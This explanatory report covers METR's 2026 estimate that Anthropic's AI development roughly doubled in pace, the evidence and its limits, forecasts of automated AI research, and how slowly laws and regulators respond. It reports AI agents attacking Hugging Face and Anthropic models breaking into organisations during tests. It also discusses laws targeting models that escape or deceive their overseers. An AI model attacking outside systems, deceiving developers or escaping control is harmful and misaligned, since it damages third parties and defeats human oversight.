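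According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. The models it had on sale therefore didn't reflect its latest progress.

METR compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says, in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

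dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. If these points are worth the same as Epoch AI's, the change is large in practical terms. A model's time horizon doubles with each gain of about 5 points, so it would have gone from doubling every four months to doubling every two.

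METR's overall judgement is less precise than the 1.9 figure. METR puts the pace at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval reflects the scatter of the scores around the trend, while the wider range of 1.3 to 3 presumably also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

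*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that extra help. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. The old pace also included whatever help AI was already giving, so the 80% doesn't measure everything AI contributes.

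### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the missing material, and METR was allowed to disclose both this and the removal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said he shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the removals made its work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret but a weaker one for withholding how much each contributes, though METR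 says some of the removed passages are hard even to describe without giving the secret away.

So readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It had reason to be careful, since Anthropic was about to hold its first public sale of shares and investors might like to hear that the company's progress had doubled. METR's researchers also disagreed about parts of the evidence, which often had more than one plausible interpretation.

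### How solid is the factor of two?

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. At 1.1, Anthropic would have gained only about five extra weeks of progress in a year, too little to call an explosion, while at 2.9 it would have gained almost two extra years. When the analysis includes models from other developers, the figure is 1.4. This suggests that the industry as a whole has accelerated less than Anthropic, though the change of sample could explain some of the gap.

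The index also covers only tasks specified well enough for a program or a language model to grade. Progress on messier work, such as deciding which research question is worth asking, may have been slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another caution from METR: progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

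The estimated speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. thezvi concedes that the released models alone would fit a single jump in Anthropic's scores, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of improvement. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. Anthropic had been more cautious in September, when it still found no sustained twofold acceleration. By thezvi's account, its report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

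dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see which stories fitted. One version had a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Another waited ten weeks after an early version of Mythos before changing the slope, to give researchers time to put the model to use, and the slope came out at 1.69 times the old one. Both fitted the points quite well. dprkay's own guess is that the pace has now roughly doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

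The chart has too few models, and its error bars are too wide, to be conclusive. But the line gets steeper in most of these versions, and most show an increase between about 1.4 and 2.

### Other things that changed

The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic bought more computers. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing, and steady growth would only have kept the index rising at its old rate. dprkay wondered whether METR's statement rules out a single large model that was ahead of the trend, as Mythos might have been, or only a lasting change in how quickly training compute grew.

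nostalgebraist offers a more interesting alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024. nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration in Epoch AI's index in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, came from OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist thinks the doubling is visible even without the unreleased models.

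OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace once, about a year apart. If reasoning models had doubled the pace everywhere in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the best companies should now be moving four times as fast as in 2023. This leads nostalgebraist to ask whether Anthropic got the same gain as OpenAI, from training models to reason on a large scale, but later.

METR allows for this, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. But it still attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, and it had access to Anthropic's data on this kind of training, which nostalgebraist did not. The evidence that would let anyone else choose between the two explanations is probably among the passages Anthropic removed. In the public version, as dprkay reproduces it, one Anthropic researcher favours a "[redacted non-AI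 factor]" as the explanation.

Hiring may have helped too. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest.

Anthropic's line should stay about as steep in 2027 as it is now if the main cause is a better training method, which gives a one-time increase in speed. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, unless something else slows progress.

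An industry's revenue growth can speed up even when none of its companies is growing any faster. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it each year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although neither company has sped up. The AI industry's growth could likewise have risen only because a faster-growing company came to make up more of the total.

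### Code and questionnaires

AI companies also publish measures of how much AI helps them, and these usually show larger gains than METR's. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also said its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

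An eightfold increase in code doesn't mean an eightfold increase in research, because researchers also read, plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the code figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every model, he found that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

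A simple version of such a calculation treats a researcher's output as

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s),

where *s* is coding's share of the job. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. With coding at a third of the job, output doubles, and with coding at half, it rises 2.8-fold. The assumption about quality matters a great deal. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and a researcher who spends a third of the job on coding produces only 1.6 times as much.

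Anthropic's staff make much larger claims. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

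AI can make some work 12 times as fast while only doubling the overall pace. If it sped up 55% of the work that much and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long. The remaining 45% would then take up about nine tenths of the time, so further gains in the work AI already does well would save little time. The polls can't show whether Anthropic is in this position or whether its staff are overestimating the gains.

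METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risks from automated research were low, and found that the argument didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey behind the argument was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

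The obvious remedy is an experiment in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR ran one, but reported in February that its results had become unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused are likely the ones AI helps most, so the experiment probably underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025, but it couldn't tell how much more.

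### Research without a researcher

AI assistance can double the pace of research while people still make the important decisions. To keep improving itself without them, AI would have to do all of the research, including making those decisions. METR's interviewees said the acceleration came mainly from assistance, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

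Anthropic's best-known measure of autonomy is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which the company put at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure also measures work rather than progress, so if Claude leads many routine projects while people lead the few that matter most, 26% exaggerates its contribution.

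OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help can still be useful, but running a thousand of them would require many human supervisors.

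Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors read the two results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

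Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. Even so, the failure fits what METR heard at Anthropic. The agents could do the clearly specified part of the job but failed at the part that depends on knowing whether an answer is worth having, which AECI doesn't measure.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while its benchmark scores were rising quickly. If he is right, the company's models were improving faster at tests than at research. Flat results don't rule out faster research, since a model that can't complete a task alone may still save a researcher hours on it. But they count against the idea that OpenAI's models were about to replace its researchers.

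Money could also become a limit. dprkay estimates from one of OpenAI's charts that the tenth of the company's researchers who use AI most were using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Three more doublings would take this to $60,000 a day. These figures are probably based on the prices customers pay, and OpenAI's own cost may be far lower. But that cost can't keep doubling every five weeks for long, so if the benefit to research depends on using ever more AI, it may level off before the models stop improving.

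### How forecasters reacted

METR's report surprised some people who follow AI closely. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. Many readers moved their forecasts earlier. thezvi changed his only slightly, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months.

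Some of the new forecast dates are very close. thezvi thought that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

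Other forecasts of short timelines predate METR's findings, so they can't have relied on them. On 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He said he held this view reluctantly and based it on public information, though as an Anthropic co-founder he was unusually well placed to interpret that information. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but a target is weaker evidence of timing than a forecast.

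The slower forecasts are also older. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when human-level AI would arrive if it arrived this century. The median answers were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. In late July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

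Much of the difference arises because people are forecasting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of skill in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate most AI research years before it met that standard. But the gap between 2027 and 2050 is probably too wide for definitions to explain all of it. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd may overestimate it, because he assumes that the last and least specified parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first.

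### What a doubled pace implies

Nobody knows how much progress lies between human-level AI and superintelligence, but suppose it would take five years at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would take two and a half years. A fast take-off, in which it takes six months, would require AI to progress ten times as fast as before, which is much more than the doubling at Anthropic.

Whether the pace keeps rising matters more. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into each of the next three years under different assumptions.

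| What happens to the pace | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2 to 1.5 and then 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 years |
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 years |
| Doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 years |
| Doubles every six months | 3 | 12 | 48 | 63 years |

Every row starts at twice the old pace, which is roughly what METR measured, so we can't tell from that figure alone which row we are in. In the last row, progress runs at twice the old pace for six months and four times the old pace for the next six, so the first year brings what would have taken three years before. A second measurement a year later would help much more.

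The economists' model from the previous section shows why a doubling in the pace of progress might not last. With λ and β both at 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of software improvement, but if effort then stays level, the rate returns to its original level by the time the software is twice as good. If software had been improving threefold a year, this would take five or six months. Research effort has to keep growing for the pace to stay doubled through a whole year. More staff and more chips could supply some of that growth, so even a lasting doubling wouldn't prove that AI was sustaining its own progress.

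METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no evidence of significant ones that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagreed on whether a shortage of experiments would hold back a large number of artificial researchers, and Anthropic's data might have helped to answer that question.

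AI progress can keep speeding up forever without becoming infinitely fast. In the economists' model, infinitely many doublings can fit into a few years because better software starts helping with research the moment it exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what happens when there is a delay. The generation time is how long it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from better AI to better research to the next AI. Unless it rapidly shrinks towards zero, growth can't become infinite at a particular date, though it can still be faster than exponential.

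Suppose each trip round the loop takes three months. The first doubles AI's ability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight and the fourth by 16. After a year, AI is 1,024 times as able in the model's units, and the growth is faster than exponential. But ability is still finite on every date, because only four trips fit into a year. People would have three months between generations, a short time but longer than the pure mathematics of an explosion suggests.

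Anthropic finished its three unreleased models within about four months, but its generation time is probably longer than the gaps between them. dprkay suspects that some of the three are versions of models Anthropic has already released, with the same initial training. Researchers also need time to learn what a new model can do, and their results then have to reach the next training run. If AI did the research itself, it could shorten the time spent learning, but the training run would still take time.

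Doubling the pace of AI development can be dangerous well before it leads to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

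McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy. If METR is right about the July models, the public waited 16 weeks to learn that one of the company's warning thresholds might have been crossed, and learned this only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

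## How long rules have taken, and how far AI moved meanwhile

The best AI models have recently doubled their time horizon about every 16 weeks, which is also how long the public waited to hear about Anthropic's July models. Laws usually take much longer. Slow legislative procedure is one cause, but a law can also be late because the people in power don't want it, or because they give companies years to comply. Of these causes, only slow procedure supports the argument that AI moves too fast for rules. A government that doesn't want a rule, for example, won't make one even if AI improves slowly.

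### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties began in stages. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had duties from August 2025. But for another year, the Commission could not investigate these companies, order changes or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

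The EU gained enforcement powers over AI models on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the AI Act was proposed. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

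The rules for high-risk systems will take longest. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. If the new dates hold, the last of these duties will begin more than seven years after the proposal.

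This longest delay has little to do with superintelligence, because it affects rules for uses such as sorting job applications and operating lifts, and an AI system could escape human control without doing either. The duties on general-purpose models are more relevant. They require companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the power to enforce them took effect after 44 months.

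### Eight doublings

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the draft Act was almost two years old. By METR's measure, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, about 274 times as long. That is a doubling about every four and a half months. In those three years the EU finished negotiating the Act, brought it into force and imposed duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission still couldn't enforce those duties.

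The number of doublings may be higher, since 16 hours is a lower bound. The GPT-4 figure also predates METR's correction, but correcting it would probably change the total by no more than about a third of a doubling. More importantly, the horizon comes mostly from software tasks and doesn't measure how well a model could escape control or how much harm it could do.

Laws also don't go out of date every time the horizon doubles. Breaking into a hospital's computers was a crime in 2023 and still is. The comparison matters most for rules that depend on what models can do and for harms that no existing law covers, and for those the next few years could be worse than the last three. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would pass 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. This is only an extrapolation,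 because nobody has tested a model on tasks that long.

### Three American states

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares similar laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also count a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York sets the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100.

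| Measure | Whom it binds | From when | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers in the EU market | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Covered for the most capable models |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | January 2026 | Covered; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | January 2027 | Covered; reports within 72 hours |
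| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Covered; reports within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | September 2026 | Left to each company's controls |

Illinois shows how quickly a legislature can work. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. State senators later replaced the whole text with rules for AI. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026 and the legislature adopted it on 29 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The governor signed it on 6 July, 46 days after the Senate vote. Illinois could move fast partly because California and New York had already written most of the rules.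 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law largely tracks theirs.

Developers then got almost 18 months before they have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, nearly 12 times as long as the bill took to go from the Senate vote to signature. Legislators chose the length of this wait. Developers need time to prepare, and auditors with the right expertise are scarce, but the leading companies already publish safety frameworks.

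The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate sent it to the House, also covers models used only inside a company. Large developers would have to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Three months is shorter than AI's recent doubling time, so regular reports could keep up with AI even where legislation can't. The bill defines reportable incidents more narrowly. If a model escaped without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

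The computing threshold may become outdated as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using a 27th of the computing, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. The National Law Review recommends that rules instead prohibit specific conduct by AI models, such as leaving a permitted environment or misleading human overseers, and let each company show how it prevents that conduct. Such a rule would need fewer revisions as models improve, but inspectors would still have to find out whether the conduct had occurred.

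### Washington

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since the companies operate everywhere. Congress has passed nothing comparable. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Under it, the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump described the accord as the companies agreeing to police themselves.

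Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers of Congress in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three Senate proposals (a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a set of safety rules) and found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

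According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of the proposed ban would stop companies from training or modifying systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Most laws let developers carry on while officials prepare the rules, but under this one any delay would prolong the pause, so companies would have a reason to help the department get ready.

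The more modest FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because Congress would have granted this authority in advance, the secretary could act within days.

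The November elections made new laws more likely. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

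Members will have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto any that pass after that. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls automated AI research a time-sensitive danger in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* and wants a joint committee on it. But according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel in their chamber to protect their own committees' powers.

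### Governments in a hurry

China made binding rules for chatbots in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The regulator and several ministries issued the rules under existing laws, so the legislature didn't need to vote. They could also borrow from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. And they narrowed the draft, exempting AI that companies hadn't offered to the public. Because the final rules don't cover AI still in the laboratory, where a loss of control might well begin, they are weak evidence that a government could regulate superintelligence in four months.

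The EU has also moved quickly. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X after sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. On 2 December a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse, began to apply across the EU. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Legislators saved time by adding the ban to the Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025.

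The harm was easy to see, and few politicians wanted to defend it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) notes that the Commission will take comments on its guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban's start date. In the same package, the EU treated missing standards as a reason to delay the high-risk rules. A ban on one kind of product is easier to apply without detailed guidance than a set of engineering requirements. Still, the EU was more willing to proceed without it when it urgently wanted the rule.

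The table converts these periods into doublings of the time horizon at one every four months.

| Measure | Period | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, last high-risk duties | Proposal in April 2021 to August 2028 | 87 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement on general-purpose models | Proposal in April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 | 16 |
| Illinois, safety frameworks and audits | Senate vote in May 2026 to January 2028 | 19 | 5 |
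| EU ban on sexual images | Investigation in January 2026 to December 2026 | under 11 | under 3 |
| EU Omnibus | Proposal in November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 | 2 |
| China's rules for generative AI | Draft in April 2023 to August 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Senate vote in May 2026 to signature in July 2026 | 1.5 | under half |

The doublings are a common measure for comparing the periods, not a record of actual progress, because AI improved more slowly in 2021. If the whole industry reached the pace that METR measured at Anthropic, every number in the last column would double. The starting points also make the fast cases look faster. The Illinois periods, for instance, leave out the time that people in other states spent writing the rules Illinois borrowed.

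### Rules that companies make for themselves

A company can change its own rules in days. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Within five days of another incident at OpenAI on 20 September, the company announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

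Every law in the table took far longer than five days. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had little way of checking. Rivals were also free to carry on.

A company can drop a safety rule just as quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise not to keep developing more capable models without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress was already speeding up at the time. The rationale for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival get ahead, but several close competitors could each use this reasoning to carry on. A law that applied to all of them would avoid the problem, at least within one country.

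The Illinois law will make such promises somewhat firmer. From 2028, large developers must follow their published safety frameworks. They can rewrite them, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have made its February change under this law by publishing a justification. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

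### From the attack to the response

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced its two-week pause 38 days after the attack began, and OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed reports on day 46.

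Illinois's 72-hour reporting rule would not have shortened the first nine days, because the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to believe an incident has occurred. If the attack had counted as an incident under that law, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 23 July, ten days after it ended. Under California's 15-day rule, the deadline would have been about 4 August. Some incidents take far longer to come out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. To shorten this first interval, a law would have to require better monitoring, so that companies notice incidents sooner and can report them.

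The Commission gained its enforcement powers 20 days after the attack ended. It sent its first formal requests for information to general-purpose model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was quick for a new regulator, but four months after the attack it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic basic questions, including how many incidents had happened, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

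The EU has few staff to ask these questions. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A larger staff could probably have learned more by November, but it would need funding.

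### Slow procedure or lack of will

The EU's high-risk rules are the clearest case of slow procedure. Companies, national bodies and technical experts have to agree on standards that work in hospitals, banks and factories across 27 countries, which would take time even if everyone supported the law. Part of the delay in enforcing the rules on general-purpose models is also procedural, because member states and the European Parliament had to agree on a long text. But the law they agreed on also included a one-year gap between the duties taking effect and the power to enforce them.

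In Washington the main obstacle is a lack of will. Congress can act quickly when enough members want to. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. On AI, Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, and Levi and colleagues describe his administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. In California, too, the governor's opposition rather than procedure stopped a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, which he vetoed after the legislature passed it. He signed the present law exactly a year later.

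Some of the delay that looks like unwillingness is still related to speed. Politicians often want to act only after seeing some harm, which is the Collingridge dilemma again, and voters can replace them only at fixed dates. Americans elected a new Congress almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and its members take office two months after that. The faster AI moves, the fewer elections and small accidents there will be before the most dangerous systems exist, so people who would eventually support rules might do so too late.

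How much procedure matters also depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. If it takes five years, a legislature that wanted rules could write them, hire inspectors and correct its first mistakes. In a fast take-off of six months or less, it might pass a bill at Illinois's speed, but it couldn't wait 18 months for the first audits. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would help in the second case if the commerce secretary were willing to use it, because the secretary wouldn't have to wait for Congress.
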